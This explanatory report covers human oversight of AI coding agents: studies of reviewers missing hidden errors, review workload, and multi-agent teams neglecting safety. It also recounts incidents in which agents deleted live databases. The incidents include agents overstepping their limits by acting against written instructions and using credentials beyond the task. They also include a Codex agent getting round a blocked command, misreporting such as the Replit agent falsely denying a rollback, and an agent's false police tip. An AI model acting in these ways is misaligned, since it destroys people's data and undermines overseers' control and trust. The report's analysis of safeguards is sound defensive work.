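Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around, not on job title. An accountant who has never used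 the programming language Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and notice when the script gets the month-end close wrong.

Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if a model judged that the user had done what they set out to do and that the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, while sessions with users rated intermediate or higher met it 28–33% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from basic competence, and mastery added little. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

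Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may just be more likely to say when they have what they asked for.

Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts get more done per instruction, but they have about five times as much output to read if they check all of it.

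Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so differences in the tasks people chose probably don't explain the whole gap. The overlap between the two measures is a bigger problem. A user who asks for tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they count as evidence of success. Neither measure captures errors that nobody noticed. If a user accepts a faulty reconciliation and thanks the agent, the session can count as a verified success. The study is good evidence that experts finish more work with agents, but weaker evidence that they catch more mistakes.

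### Catching hidden errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people catch a coding agent's errors. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality.

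Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is consistent with Anthropic's results. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

Participants couldn't tell when they had missed something. After 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also went without typing for a larger share of the successful tasks, probably because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judges reviewers by how busy they look could therefore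 reward the wrong ones.

Supervisors who catch fewer errors can look more efficient. One Useful Thing calculates that on a seven-hour task, with a 72% chance that the AI succeeds and an hour to evaluate the result, trying the AI first saves about three hours on average. The calculation assumes that the person recognizes every bad answer and then does the task by hand. If supervisors instead caught bad answers at the rates Dissanayake and colleagues measured, an advanced supervisor would let through bad work on 12% of all tasks and a beginner on 23%. But the beginner would spend about 48 minutes less per task redoing bad answers, and so would look better on a report of hours saved.

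### How much people hand over

Supervisors also have to choose what to delegate. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent and gave them 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank. The agent could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only people could submit ads. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had until afterwards, though nearly all of those with an agent guessed correctly.

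The teams made 11,024 ads, and people working with an agent made 50% more each than people working with another person. Since an all-human team had two workers, one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people together. The agents did 58% of the text work in their teams. People with an agent made 62% fewer direct edits and sent 62% more messages than people in human pairs, so they spent more of their effort giving directions.

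Other people then rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with an agent scored about 0.3 points higher for text and 0.1 points lower for images. Participants who delegated more of the text got better text but no better images. When Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, the two groups of ads performed about equally well. The ads made with agents were also more alike, a drawback for a marketing team that wants several ideas to choose from.

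The experiment took place in October 2024 with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so the quality scores don't apply to current agents. It also had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have done.

Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning surveyed 199 founders of North American technology startups for *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026, and found that founders with similar estimates of AI's ability still differed widely in what they would delegate to it. On average, the founders said there was a 74% chance they would give customer service to a person working with AI, compared with 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. Some founders saw optimistic information about AI's performance and others saw pessimistic information. The optimistic information raised their estimates of what AI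 could do by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about 4. These are stated intentions, and the founders might act differently with real customers.

A trial inside a large company could provide better evidence. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) registered a plan to randomly assign about 2,000 employees to four groups between February 17 and 27. The trial compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and a standard version of Microsoft Copilot. Its main outcome is the quality of the work. If the agents built with local knowledge did best, that would support having people who know the work design the agents. The public registration contains no results.

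### How many agents fit into a day

In an invented example, a supervisor has six agents, each agent hands in eight items a day, and a proper check takes 10 minutes. The 48 items fill an eight-hour day exactly. A seventh agent raises the total to 56. If each check still takes 10 minutes, eight items are left over every day, and the backlog reaches 40 by the end of a five-day week. The supervisor can avoid the backlog by cutting each check to about 8.6 minutes. Managers will notice a backlog but probably not shorter checks.

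Six agents are too many if the supervisor has anything else to do. If one item in four needs a second 10-minute check after the agent corrects it, each agent takes 100 minutes of the supervisor's day, which leaves time for only four agents. If writing instructions, answering the agents' questions and going to meetings also take three hours a day, the supervisor can handle only three.

Experienced developers run about that many agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at their research organization who regularly ran several coding agents at the same time. Most kept two to four sessions going, and three was the most common number, although one person had spread small, isolated jobs across 20. The interviewees said they forgot what they had asked each agent to do and missed agents that had stopped to ask a question. These problems come from switching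 between agents, so they would remain even if checking the agents' work took no time.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that planned the work, kept a record of each session and highlighted agents that needed attention. Sixteen other developers tried it on short coding tasks. With it, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, up from 2.31, and finished 5.69 of six tasks, up from 4.19. They didn't feel significantly more in control. The tasks also left out code review and merging, so the study didn't test whether the dashboard helped people check more agents' work.

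An earlier interface study had a similar result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

A supervisor's capacity also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 10 minutes per item, the supervisor in the example could handle 15 agents of the first kind or 20 of the second. One possible reason is that one system is better at flagging doubtful answers. A firm choosing between two agents should therefore compare how much review each needs, as well as how often each is right. Payments would need a target far above 76%, which would require more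 review.

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

A supervisor's skill may decline over time. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening. The operator still has to handle the rare failures, which take more skill than the routine work did.

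*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper, applies this to AI agents. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while approving steps, anticipating harm and following a long stream of actions. Current designs leave nearly all of this work to the user, with few aids. As the agent does more, the user gets less practice at the judgments that supervision requires, or in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire these skills.

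The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop, though it doesn't show that one has happened. Developers often train models on people's feedback. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so a model trained on their approvals could produce more such summaries, and users would then read even less.

Much of the evidence for the wider argument comes from older automation, chatbots and people's own accounts of losing focus. It includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that task is very different from an accountant checking an agent's invoices. A stronger test would measure how many errors the same supervisors caught before and after several months of working with agents.

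The paper disputes the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of agents were no better at catching errors, which gives this argument some support.

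Better explanations and logs are necessary, according to the paper, but they are not the full solution that others expect. Explanations can be wrong, and people rarely study them closely. An interface also can't give a reviewer rest or teach them the subject. The dashboard and display studies fit this view, because both tools made supervision easier without clearly making it more accurate.

The most far-reaching objection is that supervision will become unnecessary once developers learn to make agents reliably do what people want. According to the paper, that would require advances nobody has demonstrated, and agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of those people. This reply is reasonable for now, but it doesn't show that people will always be the best supervisors, since Anthropic's automated approval check already stops far more dangerous commands than hired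 testers do.

The paper recommends rotating staff and having supervisors regularly do some of the work without AI. It also suggests that supervisors record their own answer before they see the agent's. That takes as long as doing the job by hand, so it would suit only a sample of the work, as would having a second person repeat BNY's payment repairs.

### Workload limits and planted errors

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose that firms cap each reviewer's workload, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The firm would track how long items wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the work exceeds the limit, the firm would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the example with seven agents, checks could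 then not shrink to 8.6 minutes each unless someone decided to shorten them.

They also recommend sorting items by risk. Software would handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and people would review those that are serious, unusual or hard to undo. A milder version would give every item some human attention. Suppose 12 of the 56 daily items are high-risk and get 20 minutes each, while the other 44 get five. The total is 460 minutes, so the seventh agent fits into the day. However, an error in an item wrongly sorted as low-risk would get half as much attention as before.

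Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they review. These could be artificial failures, outputs already known to be bad, or replays of past near misses. For past cases, people with enough time would first establish the right answer, and the firm would then measure how often reviewers reached it under a normal workload.

The supervisor with six agents checks 960 items in a month of 20 working days. Planting 20 errors would add about 2% to the work. If the supervisor catches 12 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%. If they also catch 30 real errors that month, there were probably about 50 in total (30 ÷ 0.6), of which 20 got through. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so the supervisor could have missed anywhere from about 8 to 45 real errors. Several months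 of results would narrow the range.

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, more real errors are getting through than the firm thinks. Planting too many would put reviewers on alert, and the firm would overestimate how well they usually perform. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before the work reaches a customer.

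Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry, but when they describe these controls, they don't name any firm that uses them. Some firms sort work by risk. Anthropic, for example, exempts most read-only actions in Claude Code from its check. Anthropic also planted dangerous commands in its test of approval prompts, but the people it tested were hired for that test. It's unclear whether any firm regularly tests its own reviewers this way or limits how much they review.

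### Agents that work in teams

When several agents work on parts of the same job, their supervisor needs to check the whole as well as each part, because the whole can do harm even when every part looks fine. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its two goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

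Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who were each responsible for one part of the program. With the Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how safely one copy behaves alone.

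Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program. When they did see that it would miss sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

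Several obvious remedies were unreliable. In the sepsis task, a group chat somewhat helped the two most capable models, but not consistently. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close it either.

In the most reliable arrangement, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any file. The lead restored the testing and fixing that the teams had neglected. The document had little effect on testing or fixing, but seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious. In separate tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. An independent ethics lead helped there too, at least with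 Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

All the teams used Claude models, and a model also judged from the transcripts whether agents had ignored or fixed a problem. The safety lead was also an agent, so the study doesn't show that a human would do equally well in that role. It suggests that a team's supervisor should check the combined result, and that "everyone is responsible" is a poor instruction for agents.

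### Agent managers and future supervisors

Some companies are making supervising agents a separate job. Srinivasan and Wei (2026), in *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, compare the role to that of the product manager, which emerged with the software industry. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, agent managers set performance measures tied to business results, monitor the agents' work for accuracy and bias, audit decisions against company policy and oversee retraining when performance slips.

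One of the article's examples is Zach Stauber, who manages support agents at Salesforce, a business software company. In an excerpt published in Briefly's *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Stauber describes starting and ending the day "in dashboards, scorecards, and agent observability monitoring." A manager who relies on summary figures can follow far more agents than one who reads 48 items a day, but will catch only the errors that affect those figures.

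So far, the case for the role rests on examples. Despite its headline, PYMNTS gives no data showing that productivity rises with oversight. Beam AI's *What Is an Agent Manager?* notes that Wei works at Salesforce, which sells agents.

Juniors who start out supervising agents lack the experience of managers who learned the work before agents took it over. If knowledge of the work is what makes a good supervisor, these juniors will need another way to get it. The closest evidence on how they might comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. The share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see its results. The participants were also not juniors learning a job over months.

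A single warning seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one where the checks had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that juniors need to be shown the errors they miss regularly.

Firms could combine this with practice doing the work itself. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of the work for people, partly so that they build and keep the skills to supervise the rest. A junior on the finance team could process five invoices a day by hand, review others that contain planted errors, and at the end of the day get a list of the errors they missed.

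## How did agents come to delete live data and systems?

In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted live data or systems without waiting for review, so people found out only afterwards. In at least three of these incidents, someone had told the agent in writing not to take this kind of action. The agents could still do it because they had access to much more than their tasks required.

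### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was on his ninth day of building an app with Replit when he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

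Lemkin had declared a freeze with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce one on Replit. SaaStr also hadn't realized that the agent did its development work in the same database that held the live records. When some searches of the database came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data.

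The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, would not work. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. After an incident, a supervisor should look up the recovery options in the vendor's documentation rather than rely on the agent's answer.

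The Stack also doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project, and noted that Lemkin hadn't published all his prompts. Without them, outsiders can't check whether a later request seemed to lift the freeze. Either way, the agent had enough access to delete the records.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating development databases from live ones. By November 2026, according to Replit's documentation, the agent could not modify the live database and could read only a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because a column it removes from the development database is also removed from the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so this safeguard depends on the user reading the warning carefully.

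### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

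Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

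The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests, because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the Financial Times describes what the agent did with its access. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon also doesn't say what happened to the authorization prompts. Engineers may have turned them off, since a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that they had let the agent work "without intervention".

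The accounts conflict over a second outage, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In one statement, Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In another, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected an internal system outside AWS.

Neither side has described how engineers restored Cost Explorer. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards, but has named only staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. Requiring a colleague to approve each deletion could have stopped this one, but a colleague who approves an engineer's access once may never see what an agent later does with it.

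### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* is the most detailed of the four accounts. On the evening of February 26, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS.

Grigorev manages his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes them from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a list of everything it has built, called a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats the cloud account as empty. The command "terraform destroy" deletes whatever the file lists. The deletion happened in five steps:

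1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping them separate.
2. He was working on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore began building everything again. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. He told Claude to delete only the duplicates, and went to copy the state file from the old computer.
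4. Claude unpacked the copied files, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Terraform's list now described the live course platform.
5. Claude proposed using "terraform destroy" because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the command run.

The command deleted the network, the servers and the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev found out when the course website stopped loading.

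Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. By Grigorev's account, that mistake caused only the duplicates. The live platform was not in danger until the correct state file was restored.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had turned off Claude Code's permission checks. He had also told the agent not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. But the command applied to whatever was in the state file, and he didn't know the file's contents had changed. An approval prompt might not have saved the database either, since he saw the proposal and agreed to it.

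AWS had deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Its support staff found another copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. One of the tables had 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick answer from support, he had to move to a plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and stores extra backups that aren't deleted with the database. Every night, an automated job restores a backup and checks that the copy works. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project, but kept it in the same AWS account because a second account seemed like too much overhead for one person.

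### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it found a login mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed a credential to do this and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway accepted it for any action in the account, including deleting volumes. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

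PocketOS had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's instructions barred the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its request to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate and needed no confirmation.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane later accepted part of the blame, saying "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer" in a PC Gamer article reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Here we go again* (2026).

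When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The explanation may be right, but a log of the agent's requests would be better evidence. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

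Early reports overstated the permanent loss. When Crane published his account on April 25, his newest usable backup was three months old, and he was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Two days later he posted that Railway had recovered the data, as quoted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Leib reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

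Railway had kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, while PC Gamer describes a more recent backup, which could lack any bookings made after Railway saved it. Neither Crane's posts nor Railway's account gives a count of the records. PocketOS probably got back all or nearly all of its data, after a weekend when rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

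Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface too, as a staff member confirmed in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. It also delays deleting the backups, and plans to make each token's level of access clearer. The delay protects only whole volumes. When another customer accidentally deleted data inside a database and asked for the same rescue, Railway replied that the situation was very different, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

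### Instructions and technical barriers

The table compares the access each task required with the access the agent had.

| Incident | Access the task needed | Access the agent had | What should have prevented the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A development database | The live records, in the same database | A freeze stated in the conversation |
| Kiro | Not public | A role broader than Amazon expected | Authorization prompts, on by default |
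| DataTalks.Club | The new website and the duplicates | The whole course platform | An instruction to leave production alone |
| PocketOS | The test environment | Everything in the hosting account | Written rules against destructive commands |

A written instruction is part of the text a model receives before it chooses an action. It can make a forbidden action less likely, but the software will still carry out the action if the model chooses it. A technical barrier, such as the invoice agent's lack of permission to release payments, blocks the action when the agent attempts it, whatever led to the attempt.

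Even an instruction that works very well can fail with enough use. If an agent follows an instruction 99.9% of the time and has 1,000 independent opportunities to break it, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The figures are invented, but a busy agent could have that many opportunities quickly.

An instruction also works only if the agent understands its situation. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, the agent believed it was deleting test data, so a rule to protect production might not have stopped it. At DataTalks.Club, a person made a similar mistake when Grigorev agreed to the command, believing it covered only duplicates. A barrier on the live database would have prevented both deletions without anyone having to recognize the danger.

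Crane draws the same distinction, calling an agent's standing instructions "advisory, not enforcing". He wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. This would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which was acting on its own initiative, but it would have helped Grigorev less, because he might well have typed in the code.

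Some barriers are also weak. Railway checked the agent's token, but the token passed because it was valid for everything. Grigorev points out that deletion protection can be switched off with a command, so an agent with the right to change that setting could switch it off too. He also recounts a post in which a user had blocked a deletion command, and OpenAI's agent Codex wrote and ran a short program that did the same thing. Blocking specific commands leaves other ways to delete data, so it protects less than removing an account's right to delete, which stops all deletions through that account.

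The agent might still find credentials elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. Grigorev concludes that an agent doing development work should have no way to reach production, though he accepts some of the risk for his own small project.

In the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data survived because the agent's commands hadn't destroyed every copy. The owners weren't counting on the remaining copies, because the agent had told Lemkin that his didn't exist, and Grigorev and Crane couldn't see theirs. A firm can avoid relying on this kind of luck by keeping a backup under a separate login and practicing how to restore it.

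An AI agent with access to the production server of a Swedish television competition show deleted the finished season weeks before release, according to unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (October 2026). The backup system had failed too, so editors had to recut the season from raw footage.

### Would a person have made the same mistake?

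The show's broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI. Amazon made a similar argument about Kiro, saying the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action.

Some direct evidence supports this view. On April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported having used the same kind of request to delete a volume that held the company's production data. The customer had two volumes and wrote "I deleted the wrong one" (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post didn't mention an agent, although one could have sent the request. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't mention the disaster backups that rescued PocketOS two weeks later.

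The lack of a safeguard at Railway was dangerous whether a person or an agent had access. A person with an unrestricted token could have done as much damage as the PocketOS agent, so a better model would not remove the problem. Limiting an agent's access still makes sense, because a barrier also protects against people's mistakes.

The reply also assumes that people and agents would use the same access in the same way, which Grigorev doubts. He says that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run the destroy command, because he knows what that does. The mistake came from splitting the job. The agent replaced the file, Grigorev agreed to the command, and neither connected the two. At PocketOS, a human developer with a login problem in a test environment could also have searched unrelated files for a key and deleted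 a storage volume, but most would probably have asked a colleague first.

Abdelwahab argues that agents work faster than people, follow requests less closely, and often don't detect that a system is live. On this account, an agent also tends to keep going after a mistake, while a person tends to stop and get help. Railway has an interest in this explanation because it shifts attention from the company's missing safeguard to the customer's agent. Still, the PocketOS deletion fits the explanation, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

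The amount of work matters too. Suppose an engineer runs 20 commands a day on live systems and an agent runs 2,000. Even if the agent is a tenth as likely to make a serious mistake on each command, it will make ten times as many serious mistakes per day. These numbers are also invented, but they show why access that has been safe enough for staff may not be safe enough for an agent.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle the question, a company would have to compare how many serious errors people and agents make per thousand actions when they have the same permissions and do similar tasks. Amazon probably has the logs to do this but hasn't published a comparison.

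### Why public reports can't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times something could have failed. Public reports supply neither number.

Many failures stay private. Grigorev, Crane and Lemkin run small organizations and chose to write about what happened. The Kiro incident became public because employees talked to a newspaper. The Stack found that Amazon publishes only about one full account of an outage per year, so counting these accounts would miss most of what goes wrong there. Deletions that someone reversed in five minutes are even less likely to become public.

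People also disagree about which deletions to count as AI incidents. The Financial Times treats Kiro's deletion as one, while Amazon calls it an error in access settings that happened to involve an AI tool. Whether the April 13 deletion at Railway counts depends on who or what sent the request.

Incident databases repeat these problems and can add new errors. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose text is AI-generated, records "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery and lists real estate among the affected industries. Someone adding up losses from such entries would overstate this one. The 290 reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show ways that agents fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents do so.

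To calculate how often agents delete live data, we would also need to know how many sessions gave them access to it. Suppose 100 deletions became public last year, out of a real total of 1,000. The rate would be one in 1,000 if there were a million such sessions, but one in a million if there were a billion. Nobody outside the companies that run these tools can tell which is closer. Reports could also rise from one year to the next because agents were more widely used or the press was more interested, even if each agent became safer.

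If a firm's agents use accounts that can't delete live data, the firm can measure how often they try without losing any data. Each attempt appears in the log as a refused request, and dividing the number of these requests by the number of sessions gives a rate for this kind of failure.

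## Why do some errors get past the people meant to catch them?

People miss agents' errors for different reasons. An Amazon engineer acted on bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page. Reviewers at the consultancy Deloitte passed a report that cited nonexistent sources. At Anthropic, nobody noticed for ten weeks that an agent had sent the police a false tip. Adding a reviewer, the usual remedy, doesn't help if the reviewer relies on the same outdated page or never learns that there is something to review.

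### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed that outage on a faulty code deployment and discussed the incidents at a meeting of its retail technology staff on March 10.

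The Financial Times obtained Amazon's briefing note for the meeting. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, but Amazon deleted this reference from a later version, which the newspaper also saw.

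Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that Amazon's own systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. According to the company, these outages did not involve its cloud business, where the Kiro incident happened.

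Amazon's account covers the outages of a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so there may have been one AI-related incident that week and several in the months before. The two accounts also use different categories, since an "AI-assisted change" could include code that a person wrote on a tool's advice. The deletion doesn't show whether the line was true, because a manager might remove a line for being embarrassing or for being wrong.

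Amazon also doesn't say which incident involved the wiki, so there is no good reason to blame the six-hour outage on an AI tool.

### Advice from an outdated page

Amazon calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI". This is partly fair, because the page was already out of date and an engineer could have made the same mistake by reading it directly. But someone who opens an old page may see that nobody has edited it for three years, or that it mentions a retired system. A tool's answer can leave those clues out. Amazon doesn't say whether the tool showed the engineer the page it had used.

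Even a careful reader can't detect this kind of error from the advice alone. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives an example from David Loker, a vice president at CodeRabbit, which sells code review software. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's own system. Loker says the code might have passed a quick review and would then have crashed the live database. A reviewer needed to know how that database worked to catch the error.

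A second reviewer helps only if they have better information than the first. Suppose a firm has lowered the limit on purchases that managers can approve from $10,000 to $5,000, but the invoice agent reads the old policy and recommends approving an $8,000 invoice. The manager looks up the policy, finds the same outdated page and concludes the agent is right. A colleague who remembers the change would catch the error, but the firm can't count on that colleague seeing the invoice.

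Correcting the page would be more reliable, and would also fix the advice for every later invoice. The firm could restrict the agent to documents that a particular person keeps current, and have the agent show the date of each document it relies on. But updating documents is dull work that firms often neglect.

### The reported sign-off rule

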